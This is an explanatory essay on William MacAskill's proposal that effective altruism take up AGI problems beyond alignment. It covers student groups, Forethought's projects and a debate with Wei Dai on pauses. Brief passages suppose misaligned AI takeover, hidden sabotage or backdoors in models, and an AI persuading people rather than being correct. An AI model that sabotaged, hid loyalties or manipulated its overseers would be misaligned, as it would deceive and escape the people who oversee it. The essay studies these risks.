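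An AI safety course prepares students better for a research program or a policy job than an EA course does. But it starts from the assumption that AI is worth working on, whereas students in an EA course compare AI with other problems. They might discuss whether insects matter morally, or whether a donation does more good against malaria.

Joris, McCurdy and Dial (2024), in *Updates on CEA’s Pilot University Program*, acknowledged that single-cause groups were flourishing, but saw separate value in places where students can test their ideas and change their minds. Reardon and Bluhm likewise want EA groups to help people form their own views on which issues matter most. But one student organizer complained on the forum that members of their group hardly compared causes, and suspected that people were deferring to organizations such as 80,000 Hours.

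AI safety groups and EA groups also look for different students. Organizers of AI safety groups voted 9 to 2 for accepting fewer than half of applicants to an introductory course, and some groups admit only students in their third year or later who have already studied machine learning. EA courses require no technical background. In 2026, Penn's EA group admitted 22 people to its online summer course, including some who had not yet started university.

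BlueDot now teaches more than alignment and conventional policy. MacAskill was pleased that it had an AGI strategy course with readings on AI-assisted coups, though he thought it could go much further. Reardon complained that BlueDot had become too broad in another direction. He said its most accessible reading on AI risks covered discrimination, copyright and privacy before the dangers he considered most serious, and that he had met people who finished the course apparently unaware of existential risk.

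His encounters don't show how common this is, and student groups often teach the material in their own way. A group at the University of Buenos Aires also put little emphasis on catastrophe at first and let the readings introduce it. One regular, a physics professor, had come to learn how to reduce bias in her research and discovered that AI safety was a much larger subject. Most organizers preferred to be explicit from the start, voting 9 to 0.5 for mentioning catastrophic risks in their advertising.

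### The timing argument

MacAskill's main argument against the shift starts from the time students need to become useful. He supposes that a typical university group member is 20 and that almost everyone needs three years before they contribute much to AI safety. Someone who joins in 2025 would therefore contribute little before 2028. On his median forecast, that leaves only a few years of work before AGI. It leaves almost none if AGI comes sooner, which is the case where he thinks AI safety most needs more technical researchers.

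Work on other problems stays useful for longer. Even if people have succeeded or failed at alignment by 2030, they may still have to decide how to share power or what rights to give AI systems. MacAskill also thinks these problems become relatively more important if AGI takes longer, because a takeover by misaligned AI systems becomes less likely. He conceded that the argument was not yet decisive, but expected it to grow stronger over the following two years.

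The three-year figure is his own estimate, and people who train students often give shorter ones. Chin and Rodskog write that it is "not uncommon" for top students to go from vague interest to a full-time job in six to 12 months. EffiSciences, a French organization that runs AI safety courses and bootcamps, tells newcomers they could do meaningful work within two years. Khire, yix and colleagues report in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* that their group placed more than 15 members in AI safety roles in one academic year.

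MacAskill was describing nearly all students, so these examples of the most successful ones don't refute him. The Georgia Tech group calls its own year an outlier, and a person can get a job well before doing anything important in it. But if AGI is close, preparing quickly makes a large difference for students who can do it. If AGI arrives at the end of 2028, a student recruited in autumn 2025 would have a few months to contribute after three years of preparation, but more than two years after one year of preparation. If it arrives at the end of 2035, the student would have about seven years in the first case and nine in the second, so the speed of training would matter much less.

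The timing argument concerns which problems students should learn about, and an AI safety group can teach them about power grabs as well as alignment, as BlueDot has begun to do. So the argument supports a broader syllabus more directly than it supports keeping EA groups.

MacAskill's second argument for EA groups is that university students are open to strange new ideas and can study them in depth, which he thinks the newer problems especially require. A general EA group has more room for this than a course meant to prepare people for existing jobs. But outside AI safety, few jobs working on these problems exist yet, so many students who become interested in them will have to do something else first.

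### The boom in AI safety, and a compromise

The best reply MacAskill had heard was that AI safety is booming. An AI safety group can recruit students while interest is high, and a university with only an EA group misses that chance. Some students who would come to a talk on AI safety would never join a club about doing the most good. Zabel had the same worry in 2022.

There is good evidence that AI safety jobs are booming. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the number of technical AI safety organizations is growing by 24% a year and their staff by 21%. At that rate, the number of staff would rise by about three-quarters in the three years MacAskill allows for training. The evidence about students' interest is mostly anecdotal, such as the Penn organizer's impression of what is popular on campus. Even if a boom makes recruits easier to find, it also makes AI safety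 less neglected.

MacAskill found the reply strong enough that he would judge each university separately. Where possible, he wanted AI safety groups to cover more of the neglected problems, and campuses to have both EA and AI safety groups, with shared events on preparing for AGI. The organizers who voted against joint socials had similarly suggested occasional joint events while the communities developed independently. Joris and colleagues thought EA groups might also share a campus space with groups for particular causes.

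Finding enough people to run two groups is difficult in practice. Chin and Rodskog say that the students best suited to starting one are often busy with other ambitious plans, and groups of both kinds struggle to replace organizers who graduate. The Penn organizer had to spend tens of hours reading old files and emails to learn how the EA group worked, and now wants to revive the AI safety group too. The organizer has asked for volunteers to help run it and teach its course.

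## The proposal to take up neglected AGI problems beyond alignment

MacAskill's advice to student groups was part of his October 2025 proposal that the whole movement take up AGI problems beyond alignment. He and others had been working toward that proposal for almost two years.

### From a list of projects to a research program

In January 2024 the researcher Lukas Finnveden published *Project Ideas for Making Transformative AI Go Well* (2024), a set of lists whose full title adds "Other Than by Working on Alignment". He thought most of the projects would be valuable even if aligned AI were guaranteed, and that some would matter most if misaligned AI were inevitable. They fell into four groups:

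- Governance during explosive growth. His favorite project was to write norms for how states and AI companies should act if an intelligence explosion is possible, meaning a period in which AI rapidly speeds up research, including research on AI.
- Epistemics, or how people reach well-founded beliefs. He wanted an organization that used AI to investigate important questions, and laws against harmful AI persuasion.
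- Digital minds. AI companies already had ideas for treating possibly sentient systems well, and he wanted someone to work them out in enough detail to be easy to follow.
- Backup plans and cooperation. Researchers could study which traits of an AI's personality are easy to influence, so that a misaligned system would at least be a less dangerous one.

Finnveden said that few of the ideas were original and that most were informal notes that needed more thought before anyone could start work on them. He tagged each idea with the skills it required, such as machine learning, philosophy or advocacy.

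MacAskill, Max Dalton, Tom Davidson and Amrit Sidhu-Brar founded Forethought in mid-2024 to study how to get through a possibly rapid transition to superintelligent AI. They call this kind of big-picture research macrostrategy. According to its launch announcement, the group had enough money from two wealthy donors to last until about March 2026 and expected to stay small. Forethought's website now hosts Finnveden's lists. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, MacAskill called his new field "AGI preparedness".

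William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse made the case for working on neglected AGI problems beyond alignment in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They argued against a view they considered common among people who expect superintelligence, that everything depends on alignment. On that view, humanity either fails at alignment and loses control for good, or succeeds and has aligned AI solve the rest of its problems.

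They estimated that the total cognitive work of AI systems was growing more than 500 times as fast as human research effort, which grows by less than 5% a year. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort would grow far faster than it does now. They thought this would probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, but human deliberation and political institutions would not speed up to match. If the events of the past century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

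MacAskill and Moorhouse call the most important problems that would follow AGI "grand challenges". A development counts as one if how people handle it changes the expected value of the future by at least 0.1% of the difference in value between immediate, painless extinction and a civilization whose members all work together for the best outcome. This threshold is lower than that for existential risk. A technology that might let a dictatorship permanently seize 1% of all resources could meet it.

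They accept that people can leave some of these problems to aligned superintelligence. There is little point in searching by hand for new drugs if AI will soon do it much better, and most work on nanotechnology can also wait. But some problems arrive before superintelligence does. A group could use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and would then control the more capable AI that came later. Other problems need solutions that take years, such as treaties and new institutions. And some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power to a 20% chance of all of it, but once one of them has superintelligence, it has no reason to share.

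The first reason is the strongest, because an AI that faithfully obeys whoever seized power will not undo the seizure. The bargain is less secure because each side must trust the other to keep its promise after the balance of power has changed, and MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that making such promises credible would be very hard.

### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill made a more general argument in his essay series Better Futures. In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures*, he distinguishes two ways to improve the long-term future. One is to raise the chance of surviving this century, which means avoiding extinction, AI takeover and other outcomes with roughly no value. The other is to raise the value of the future if humanity survives, which he calls flourishing.

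He illustrates the difference with numbers close to his own views. Suppose the chance of survival, *S*, is 80%, and a surviving civilization would on average achieve only 10% of the value it could, so that flourishing, *F*, is 10%. Removing every threat to survival adds 20 percentage points of a future worth 10%, or 2% of the best feasible future. Making the future as good as possible, given survival, adds 90% of that value in the 80% of cases where humanity survives, or 72%. The second problem is then 36 times as large as the first:

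$$\frac{S(1-F)}{(1-S)F} = \frac{0.8 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.1} = 36$$

The result depends heavily on *F*. If a surviving civilization would achieve 50% of what it could, the ratio drops from 36 to 4, and at 80% the two problems are equally large. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate *F*. The critique *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* also objects to a model in the series that multiplies factors between zero and one, because the result can never be negative and people could easily create a future worse than no future at all. MacAskill counts avoiding astronomical suffering as part of flourishing, but the essays concentrate on making good futures better.

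The ratio also compares complete solutions, which nobody can achieve. MacAskill considers it unclear how much anyone can do about flourishing. He calls this the strongest argument against his view and concludes only that the two kinds of work are of similar priority. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), the last essay of the series, he wrote that the case "stands or falls" with the concrete actions people can take, and added that he had not deeply vetted those he listed. Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* summarizes these actions, which include preventing autocracy, governing the projects that build superintelligence, deciding what character AI should have, and improving AI for reasoning and coordination.

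### The third way

MacAskill first wrote *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* as a memo for the 2025 Meta Coordination Forum. In it, he described two attitudes to EA that he had encountered as AI safety grew into its own field. People who worked on AI safety and governance often treated EA as a legacy movement that would fade away, and didn't mind. The most favorable version of this view is that EA spotted the importance of AI about ten years before most people did, but people now working on AI no longer need its tools for exploring causes. Others wanted EA to return to global health, animal welfare and effective giving.

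MacAskill rejected the first attitude because he thought EA had spotted only part of what mattered about AI. Claire Zabel, whose 2022 memo had urged recruiters to talk less about EA, agreed in a comment that this shift had since gone too far. She added that most of EA's intellectual core still held its values but no longer saw the movement as the best way to act on them. Against the second attitude, MacAskill argued that AI is better understood as a set of predictions about the world than as one cause among several, and that even someone who cares only about global development should ask how the AGI transition could benefit the poor.

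MacAskill's third way was for EA to continue its existing work while making a good transition to a post-AGI society a major focus and part of its identity. He compared the task to that of the Enlightenment thinkers, who helped establish the institutions and culture of the modern era. In a footnote, he likened his plan to Ben West's "forefront of weirdness" scenario, though in MacAskill's version AI safety remains one of EA's causes.

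He kept all the usual causes and added about ten more. He called the list illustrative and did not rank it. The main additions were these:

| Problem | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| AI character | How AI systems should behave in the many situations they meet, and whether they should mostly follow instructions or have virtues of their own |
| AI welfare | Whether AI systems can be conscious or suffer, and how to treat them while nobody knows |
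| Rights of AIs | Whether AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts, sue or vote |
| Persuasion | AI that argues skillfully for any claim, and people who become so wary that they reject good advice too |
| AI for better reasoning | Tools that check claims, make forecasts and help rivals reach agreements |
| Human coups using AI | A small group that seizes power with automated forces |
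| Democracy | Keeping democratic institutions working as AI shifts wealth and power |
| Gradual disempowerment | People handing work and decisions to AI until they have little influence left, with no seizure of power |
| Space governance | Who may use resources beyond Earth or settle other star systems |

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* explains why several of these are hard. Today even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who can desert. An automated army would remove that check. If conscious AI systems deserve a political voice, giving each system one vote would give most power to whichever copied itself fastest. A country that gained an early lead in space industry could come to dominate the others without attacking anyone.

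AI could improve or worsen people's reasoning. MacAskill and Moorhouse fear that whoever can pay for AI will have tireless advocates for any falsehood, but they also cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%. The effect lasted a couple of months.

The problems also interact. Giving AI systems some rights might weaken their motive to seize power, but it could rule out some methods of aligning them and give them more power to start with. Merging all AGI development into a single project would reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety, but it would also make it easier for a few people to take control. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that working on one problem in isolation risks making the others worse.

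### How much of the movement

MacAskill gave rough numbers for the plan. At least 30% of EA's curriculum might cover causes other than AI safety, biological risks, animal welfare and global health. About 50% of its online debate might be about the AGI transition, because the ideas are fresher and AI attracts more interest. Perhaps 15% of people might work mainly on the newer causes, rising to 30% or more over time. Half or more might keep in mind the option of moving into them within a few years.

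Thirty percent of an eight-week course would be between two and three weeks. One commenter preferred a separate course because they thought some people would resent an introduction dominated by AI, and others would resent one full of questions that fast AI progress might soon make redundant. Another worried that if more than 50 to 60% of EA's discussion were about AI, newcomers would no longer see that the same principles can lead to different causes.

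The shares are judgments, not calculations. They concern how to divide the whole movement, while his main argument concerns where one more person would do the most good. An area can stop being the best place for the next person long before 15% of the movement has moved there.

### How neglected the problems are

MacAskill gave two main reasons for the third way. One was that the AGI problems outside technical alignment and biological risk are together at least as important as those two and much more neglected. AI safety has well-established training programs, such as the MATS fellowship. He estimated that some employers offered starting pay of around $1 million a year, including equity, for technical safety research. People who campaign publicly on the other problems earn far less and attract more hostility. He thought someone who made a neglected problem such as AI-enabled coups more concrete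 might be doing the most valuable work anyone could do.

He conceded that this argument could look weak to someone who thinks an AI takeover very likely. Toby Ord commented that it might hold up even then. If there is a 90% chance that misaligned AI takes over, and a 90% chance that a world which avoids takeover squanders most of its potential, the chance of a future close to the best is 1%. Completely solving either problem would raise it to 10%. Halving both risks would raise it to about 30%, and would probably be easier.

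MacAskill replied with a less symmetrical case. If the risk of takeover is 90% and the other problems would halve the value of the future, the future's expected value is 5% of what it could be. Eliminating the takeover risk would raise that to 50%, and halving both problems would raise it to 41%. He still favored working on both, since halving two problems is probably easier than eliminating one.

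The arithmetic holds only if what people do about the other problems now will still matter after superintelligence arrives. One commenter doubted this because they expected superintelligence to take decisions out of human hands almost by definition, for good or ill. Most of the listed causes would then matter only if they helped to produce a friendly superintelligence. Another commenter replied that democracy, persuasion and coups would affect how well people get through the intelligence explosion itself. The reply is convincing for these three causes, which concern the period when people are still in charge, but less so for space governance.

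Two other objections concerned neglectedness. The first was that AI ethicists and others outside EA had long worked on some of these problems, such as the effect of AI on democracy, so counting only effective altruists made the problems look more neglected than they were. The second was that a field can be neglected because it is hard to do anything useful there. One commenter agreed that digital minds and AI character were about as important as AI safety, but would not send more people into them. With few mentors and little feedback, newcomers could easily achieve nothing or steer a young field in a bad direction.

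Under 80,000 Hours' formula, even a problem that nobody works on scores zero if extra effort wouldn't solve any of it. Few people have tried to solve these problems, so nobody knows how solvable most of them are. That is a good reason for some researchers to investigate, but it doesn't justify moving hundreds of people at once.

### The fit with EA habits of thought

MacAskill also thought the new causes suited effective altruists unusually well, because work on them benefits from people who follow an argument to an odd conclusion, compare problems by size and change their minds quickly. Some of his colleagues made the related argument that people with an EA outlook do the most valuable work even within AI safety. He offered a list of prominent safety researchers who had posted or commented on the EA Forum. The list shows that EA attracted many influential people, but not that the outlook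 made them better researchers, since it leaves out people with the same outlook who achieved less.

A commenter who worked on several of these problems, including gradual disempowerment, questioned whether effective altruists were a good fit for them. The commenter thought their tendency to judge actions by the consequences for individuals could distort questions about culture, institutions and what counts as one AI. The commenter would probably not press a button that doubled the number of people in these fields if the newcomers leaned toward consequentialism. Another reader thought effective altruists overrate speculative philosophical questions because they enjoy them, and admitted to sharing this taste. After trying to correct for it, the reader was less sure the new causes were important.

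MacAskill responded to such worries by saying that ideally many groups would do this work, not just EA. But hardly anyone was doing it, and he thought it was better for effective altruists to do it than for no one to. He compared the situation to the early years of AI alignment, when almost everyone involved came from EA or the closely related rationalist community.

The comparison supports his case for beginning the work, but it is less reassuring about what happens next, because the first people in a field choose its terms and questions. Researchers disagree, for example, about whether gradual disempowerment is plausible. One commenter found the scenario coherent but very unlikely, expecting AI systems either to seize power outright or to become so well aligned that they serve their owners almost perfectly. If the first people in the field all reason in the same way, they may settle such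 a dispute too early.

### A movement "intellectually adrift"

MacAskill's second main reason was that EA itself needed new questions. He found the EA Forum "pretty underwhelming" and thought LessWrong, the rationalist community's forum, was a much better place to get a serious response to an idea. Much of the best thinking by effective altruists took place in private documents and chat channels. He thought the decline could reinforce itself, since people avoid a forum that seems dull, but that a revival could too, as LessWrong's had. The new causes are full of unanswered questions, which might start such a revival.

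Nick Laing, who had also criticized the 80,000 Hours decision, replied that a movement doesn't need constant intellectual breakthroughs to do good. He pointed to recent practical successes:

- GiveWell had raised $310 million in a year from donors other than Open Philanthropy, its highest total yet.
- Charities that began in an EA incubator were attracting multi-million-dollar budgets from outside the movement.
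- Campaigners had made impressive progress against factory farming.

Laing noted that most of the world's largest nonprofits are over 50 years old, and that ideas often take years to produce results. He was wary of urging people to move on too quickly from a cause in which they had built up skills and contacts.

MacAskill said he had been describing one major problem, not judging the movement as a whole, and that he cared about new ideas only as a means to doing good. EA aims to do the most good, and if some causes are many times better than others, it loses much of the good it could have done by picking the wrong ones. He expected more change in the next two decades than in the last two centuries, so it would be surprising if the best priorities stayed the same. He also warned that movements tend to become rigid, giving the example of environmentalists who oppose nuclear power.

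Laing's examples are good evidence that EA's established programs were doing well, and the flat Forum figures that CEA later reported for 2025 are consistent with MacAskill's complaint, so both may be right. An academic commenter said the Forum was quieter because people who once wrote for it now publish in magazines and journals, where editors scrutinize their ideas and more people read them. If so, part of the apparent decline is due to debate moving elsewhere.

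MacAskill's answer shows that EA should keep reconsidering its priorities, but not that his list is the right result. One commenter argued that comparing causes becomes more valuable when their number grows from about five to 10 or 20, and that the post put too much weight on joining the new causes and too little on finding out which ones deserve the effort. Another found the argument based on EA's condition unpersuasive because it seemed to start from the movement's troubles and work back to a remedy; a cause could revive EA without being a good one.

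### Culture or growth

CEA had made growth the center of its strategy. MacAskill thought growth was still extremely valuable, but that improving EA's culture was now worth more. In a footnote he borrowed a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function, to explain why:

$$V = A K^{a} L^{1-a}$$

Here *V* is the good EA does, *K* is its money, *L* is its labor, and *A* stands for culture, institutions and knowledge, which determine how well EA uses its money and labor. The exponent *a* measures how much money matters relative to labor. He guessed *a* is below 0.5 for work on existential risk or better futures, because it depends more on people than on money.

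Because *A* multiplies everything else, improving it is worth more in a larger movement. The table sets *A* at 1 and compares a movement that has 100 units each of money and labor to one twice that size. The value of *a* does not affect the comparison as long as money and labor are equal.

| | *K* = *L* = 100 | *K* = *L* = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Good done | 100 | 200 |
| Gain from improving *A* by 10% | 10 | 20 |
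| Gain from 10% more money and labor | 10 | 20 |
| Gain from one more unit of each | 1 | 1 |

The gain from a 10% improvement in culture doubles from 10 to 20, while one more unit of money and labor still adds 1. The gain from better culture also rises if only money grows. With *a* at 0.4, four times the money and the same number of people raise the good done from 100 to about 174, so a 10% improvement in culture then adds about 17. MacAskill's point is that improving culture becomes more valuable as resources grow, and he expected billions of dollars in new donations from people whose wealth had grown with AI companies, as well as more labor, some of it done by AI.

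The model contains no costs, so it still can't determine where the next dollar should go. Suppose raising and recruiting one more unit of money and labor costs $1 million, and improving culture by 1% costs $1.5 million. In the smaller movement, a million dollars buys 1 unit of good through growth and about 0.67 through culture. In the larger one, it buys 1 unit through growth and about 1.33 through culture. But if the improvement in culture costs $3 million, growth is the better investment in both. Culture may also cost more to change in a larger movement, which would offset some of its advantage.

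MacAskill then tried to allow for the fact that money is a poor substitute for dedicated people. Economists usually do this with a function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, meaning that how easily one input can replace the other stays the same at every scale. His version appears first below, and the standard one second:

$$V = A\left(K^{\rho} L^{1-\rho}\right)^{1/\rho} \qquad\qquad V = A\left(aK^{\rho} + (1-a)L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

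MacAskill's formula multiplies the two inputs inside the brackets, whereas the standard form adds them. With *ρ* below zero, as he wanted, his formula gives absurd results. If *ρ* is −1, it reduces to *AK*/*L*², so quadrupling the number of people would cut the good done to a sixteenth. The standard form behaves as he intended. With *ρ* at −1 and *a* at 0.4, quadrupling the money alone raises the good done from 100 to about 143, compared with 174 in the simpler model. His third formula makes the same mistake and adds an exponent for diminishing returns. MacAskill wrote that he was not an economist and hoped someone would supply a better model. His main point still holds in the standard form.

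His better reasons for favoring culture lie outside the model. If AGI is near, fundraising and recruitment may take too long to pay off, while people already in the movement can change what they work on fairly quickly. He also thought getting priorities slightly wrong could mean doing a tenth as much good. If so, better priorities could add far more than the 20 to 25% growth in CEA's programs in 2025.

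But nobody can measure *A*. MacAskill thought metrics suited culture poorly and compared improving it to tending a plant, where you look for problems and fix them. That may be sensible, but it makes it hard to tell whether an attempt to improve the culture has worked, and harder still to tell what was given up for it.

### The limits he conceded

MacAskill's greatest concern was that the newer fields could not yet take in many people. He expected a lot of discussion at first, with a few people doing research or building organizations while most pursued other careers and waited for the fields to mature. This reminded him of work on AI takeover and pandemics around 2014. CEA counts about 2,700 people in high-impact jobs who recently used its programs. If 15% of them moved to the new causes, they would need about 400 positions. Forethought, one of the few organizations devoted to these problems,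 planned to stay small.

He also conceded that the work would achieve less if AGI were only about three years away, but he doubted that people should concentrate on that case. Very short timelines would bring more chaos and less understanding, making events harder to steer, and the future would probably be less valuable even if humanity survived. Longer timelines would give a young field time to grow. He thought there was a reasonable chance that AI would not surpass people within ten years, and he planned to keep his own focus for five years and then reassess. The independent researcher Wei Dai objected that some of these problems may be unsolvable in the time available without a long pause in AI development.

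### What followed

A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy replied to the post by inviting applications for field-building, which means recruiting, training and connecting people to work on a problem. The team would not fund every cause on MacAskill's list, but it was open to funding more of them than it received applications for. Some of these fields were therefore short of people with a plan more than they were short of money. The EA Forum also held a highlight week on the Better Futures essays.

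For 2026, Forethought's *Research on how to navigate the transition*, a funding appeal, proposed research on AI character, AI-enabled coups and the next steps from Better Futures. Forethought's list of MacAskill's articles shows five between late February and late April, two of them on how AI systems should behave. One of the others, dated 26 March, was "Concrete Projects in AGI Preparedness", which he wrote with Moorhouse. A version for newsletter readers, Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence*, describes eight projects roughly in order of enthusiasm:

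1. An independent organization to test the character of AI models and check whether they behave as their developers' published specifications require.
2. Preparations for AI to do macrostrategy itself, including training data, benchmarks and agreements to rent computing power.
3. An organization to look for sabotage and hidden loyalties in AI models.
4. A broker for deals with AI systems, which would reward misaligned ones for revealing themselves and helping with alignment.
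5. Tools that improve public reasoning, such as a service that scores how often pundits' predictions come true.
6. Tools that help people cooperate, such as AI monitors that can confirm compliance with a treaty without revealing secrets.
7. A think tank on space governance.
8. A coalition of AI researchers who pledge to act together, for instance by boycotting a company that crosses an agreed line.

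Forethought's case for the second project was that having AI capable of good strategic reasoning even three to six months earlier could matter a great deal during an intelligence explosion. Such reasoning is hard to train because there are few correct answers to learn from, so people may have to write and grade many examples by hand. Forethought also suggested being ready to spend well over $100 million on running the models.

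The coalition also has limited time to act. Researchers have influence because AI companies depend on them, and they would lose most of it once AI could do their jobs. Forethought recommended modest conditions that nearly everyone could accept, such as requiring AI to refuse to help with blatant seizures of power.

These eight projects are more specific than Finnveden's notes of two years earlier, but they cover many of the same topics. The reasoning tools correspond to his idea of an organization for AI-assisted investigation, and the broker corresponds to his backup plans for misaligned AI. Several of the projects, especially the search for sabotage, would also count as AI safety under most definitions. None is mainly about AI welfare, although MacAskill had included it in his list of causes and Finnveden had given digital minds their own category.

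Most of the eight projects were proposals for other people to take up, and it is unclear how many anyone had started by late 2026. Forethought itself was working on AI character and space governance. Its work on space governance included a six-month fellowship with three full-time scholars, supported by one or two more full-time posts and experts in space law. It was much less confident about space than about the other projects, because space might become important only late in an intelligence explosion. It hoped the fellows would help settle whether space would matter earlier. If so, a small institute could have unusual influence, because Forethought estimated that the whole space industry spends only tens of millions of dollars a year on lobbying.

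## Whether the wider program can succeed without slowing AI

Forethought's projects only make sense if people can do useful work on the newer AGI problems in the time that remains. In the comments on *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, Wei Dai objected that they may not have enough time without a long pause in AI development.

### Problems that may take decades

Dai gave three examples. To know how to treat AI systems, people may need a good understanding of consciousness, one of the hardest problems in philosophy. Power may concentrate because of the nature of AGI or the economics that follow it, in which case there may be no good remedy. To protect people from AI manipulation, researchers may have to solve what Dai calls metaphilosophy, roughly what good philosophical reasoning is and how to recognize it. A filter that blocks manipulation but lets honest argument through has to tell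 them apart, and people have no agreed way to do that on moral and political questions. Dai expected solving metaphilosophy to take at least several decades, judging by similar fields such as the philosophy of mathematics.

Dai also worried that people in the movement who build their careers and reputations on these problems would tend to believe they had good approaches to them. They might then resist the conclusion that only a long pause would give them enough time to solve the problems, which would make a pause harder to agree on. Dai traced his self-doubt to his early career in cryptography, where someone would soon find the flaw in a scheme he had thought secure. A person who proposes a theory of AI rights may never have it refuted so clearly.

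The prediction is plausible, but working on a hard problem can also have the opposite effect. Someone who spends two years on machine consciousness and finds no way to settle the question has a good reason to ask for more time. Dai asked only that the movement note early on that these problems may be unsolvable without a long pause, and MacAskill could do that without giving up the rest of his proposal.

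### How much a delay is worth

MacAskill replied that the aim should be to do as much expected good as possible, whether or not anyone fully solves the problems. He said he favored slowing the intelligence explosion, particularly by pausing once AI reaches human level. He had in mind a "software-only" explosion, in which AI systems improve AI through better software without waiting for more chips, so the process might last only months.

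He argued that the value of extra time grows no faster than its logarithm. On a logarithmic curve, every doubling of the time is worth the same:

$$\log 1 - \log 0.5 = \log 20 - \log 10 = \log 2$$

Lengthening the explosion from 6 months to 1 year therefore gains as much as lengthening it from 10 years to 20, so each month of the shorter delay gains 20 times as much as a month of the longer one. MacAskill also thought the shorter delay would be far easier to achieve.

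This curve suits someone who has little idea how hard a problem is. If the problem is equally likely to take one to two years, two to four, or four to eight, then each doubling of the available time adds the same chance of success. MacAskill expected the true curve to flatten even faster, because nobody can do better than a complete solution. He also saw special gains from a short delay, which would keep people from being taken by surprise and might be enough to reach "viatopia". This is his word for a society that can steer toward a good future without yet knowing what that future looks like.

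Dai answered with a case in which the later years are worth more. He asked readers to compare two formulas:

$$f(x) = 1 - \frac{1}{2^{\,1 + x/10}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad f(x)^4$$

Let *f* be the chance that people have solved one problem after a pause of *x* years. It starts at one half, and each decade of pause halves the chance of failure. If there are four such problems and they are independent, the chance of solving them all is *f*⁴.

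| Length of pause | One problem solved | All four solved | Added by the last ten years, for all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 0.50 | 0.06 | n/a |
| 10 years | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 20 years | 0.875 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| 30 years | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.19 |

Each decade adds less than the one before to the chance of solving a single problem, but the second decade adds slightly more than the first to the chance of solving all four, because solving one problem achieves little while people are still likely to fail at another. Going from 6 months to 1 year raises the chance of solving all four by only 1 percentage point, while going from 10 years to 20 raises it by 27.

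The value of an extra year depends on how many problems there are. With two problems, each extra year is worth less than the one before. With four, each is worth more than the one before until the tenth year, and less after that. With eight, the turning point comes at 20 years.

It also depends on needing every solution. If each solved problem instead secured a quarter of the possible value, the expected value would follow *f*, and the early years would be worth the most. The same would be true if the problems would either all be solved or all remain unsolved, perhaps because one advance in philosophy would settle them all. The example also leaves out the downsides of waiting, such as the risk that a pause collapses or that a dictatorship uses the time to entrench itself.

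MacAskill has some reason to accept that the problems combine multiplicatively. In one of his Better Futures models, a single very bad factor makes the overall result bad, no matter how good the others are, and Toby Ord's arithmetic about takeover had the same form. People who reason this way should value long pauses more than a logarithmic curve would imply.

Dai gave two more reasons to value the later years of a long pause. People with enhanced intelligence might grow up during the pause and speed up the research, with each new cohort adding to the effect. Humanity might also learn enough to make a near-optimal decision about AI, such as pausing until the risk became acceptable, and the last bit of progress needed to reach that point would be very valuable. But this second reason could equally favor a short delay, if governments needed six more months to agree on a longer one.

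Dai pointed out that his original objection does not depend on the shape of the curve. Even if the first months are worth most, overconfident researchers could make those months harder to win. The shape matters more to campaigners choosing what to demand. On Dai's numbers, the extra decade is worth about 28 times as much as the extra half-year, so campaigners should still ask for the half-year if they are more than 28 times as likely to get it.

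Another reader asked why MacAskill had written about making AGI go well when he favored slowing it down. The reader argued that if there is a significant chance that AGI goes very badly, slowing it is the best thing to do in any case. MacAskill's list of causes has no entry for slowing AI, though AI safety could include it. A fair defense of the list is that if a pause is unlikely, someone has to prepare for AGI to arrive without one. But newcomers who use the list to choose a career would not learn from it that MacAskill wants a slowdown.

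### Letting AI do the work

MacAskill also saw ways to make progress without a delay. Developers could do the tedious work of training AI on these problems so that it begins to help months earlier. They could also agree to make AI obey the law and to check models for hidden backdoors, which would make coups harder and wouldn't require settling a deep question first.

Dai thought that relying on AI could backfire badly. People can judge progress on these problems only by what they find convincing, and it may be easier for an AI to exploit that than to be right. Researchers already have a similar problem when they use one language model to grade another during training. Dai also wondered what Grok would tell Elon Musk about philosophy, since leaders might get different answers from different systems.

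A later commenter, who was considering a grant program in this area, asked MacAskill which of several positions he held. One was that a sane world would pause AI development for decades, but since this one won't, people should make AI better at philosophy and hope for the best. Another was to leave the philosophy entirely to AI, on the grounds that Claude already reasons about it better than the US president, Musk or the general public.

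The commenter agreed with Dai that a pause was the best course, but asked what he would do with $1 billion of AI labor if no pause happened. Dai said he would want advice on strategy, which he thinks humans are terrible at, and might start by asking the AI what questions he should be asking. He added that AI might speed up strategy and philosophy more than science, because neither has to wait for experiments. His answer is close to Forethought's 2026 proposal to prepare AI for macrostrategy. Without a pause, then, Dai and MacAskill would want some of the same work, though Dai would trust the results less.

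### Whether effective altruists would ask the right questions

More time would not help much if researchers framed the problems badly. The commenter who would not double the number of people in these fields if the newcomers were mostly consequentialists also criticized the list of problems. Persuasion, power concentration, AI character and AI welfare all start from individuals: whose beliefs change, who holds power, what an AI is like and whether it suffers. The commenter thought a different starting point would better suit some related questions, such as how AI will change culture, how power passes from individuals to structures that nobody designed, and what kinds of identity an AI can have.

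Identity is perhaps the clearest case. A company can run a million copies of one model at once, each playing a different character for a different user. An effective altruist estimating how much suffering is at stake will want to count the individuals, but it is unclear whether to count the model, the copies or the characters. Assuming that copies are like people would settle this main question before any research is done.

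One reply suggested pairing consequentialists with virtue ethicists, who ask what a good character is, and with people from other traditions. Papers could also be required to address likely objections from other traditions. That would take little effort and might expose some blind spots. MacAskill's reply that some work is better than none is less convincing here, because the commenter feared that a large influx of newcomers could make the existing work worse even if each of them was reasonable.

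Dai, who does not call himself an effective altruist, had a related concern. He thought EA attracts people who are too certain that a particular kind of altruism is correct, and that this certainty may help them run charities but is a weakness in a field that needs philosophical judgment. He made an exception for people like MacAskill who discuss their uncertainty openly. He also feared that with EA at the center, outsiders would think they had to be unusually altruistic to find the problems interesting.

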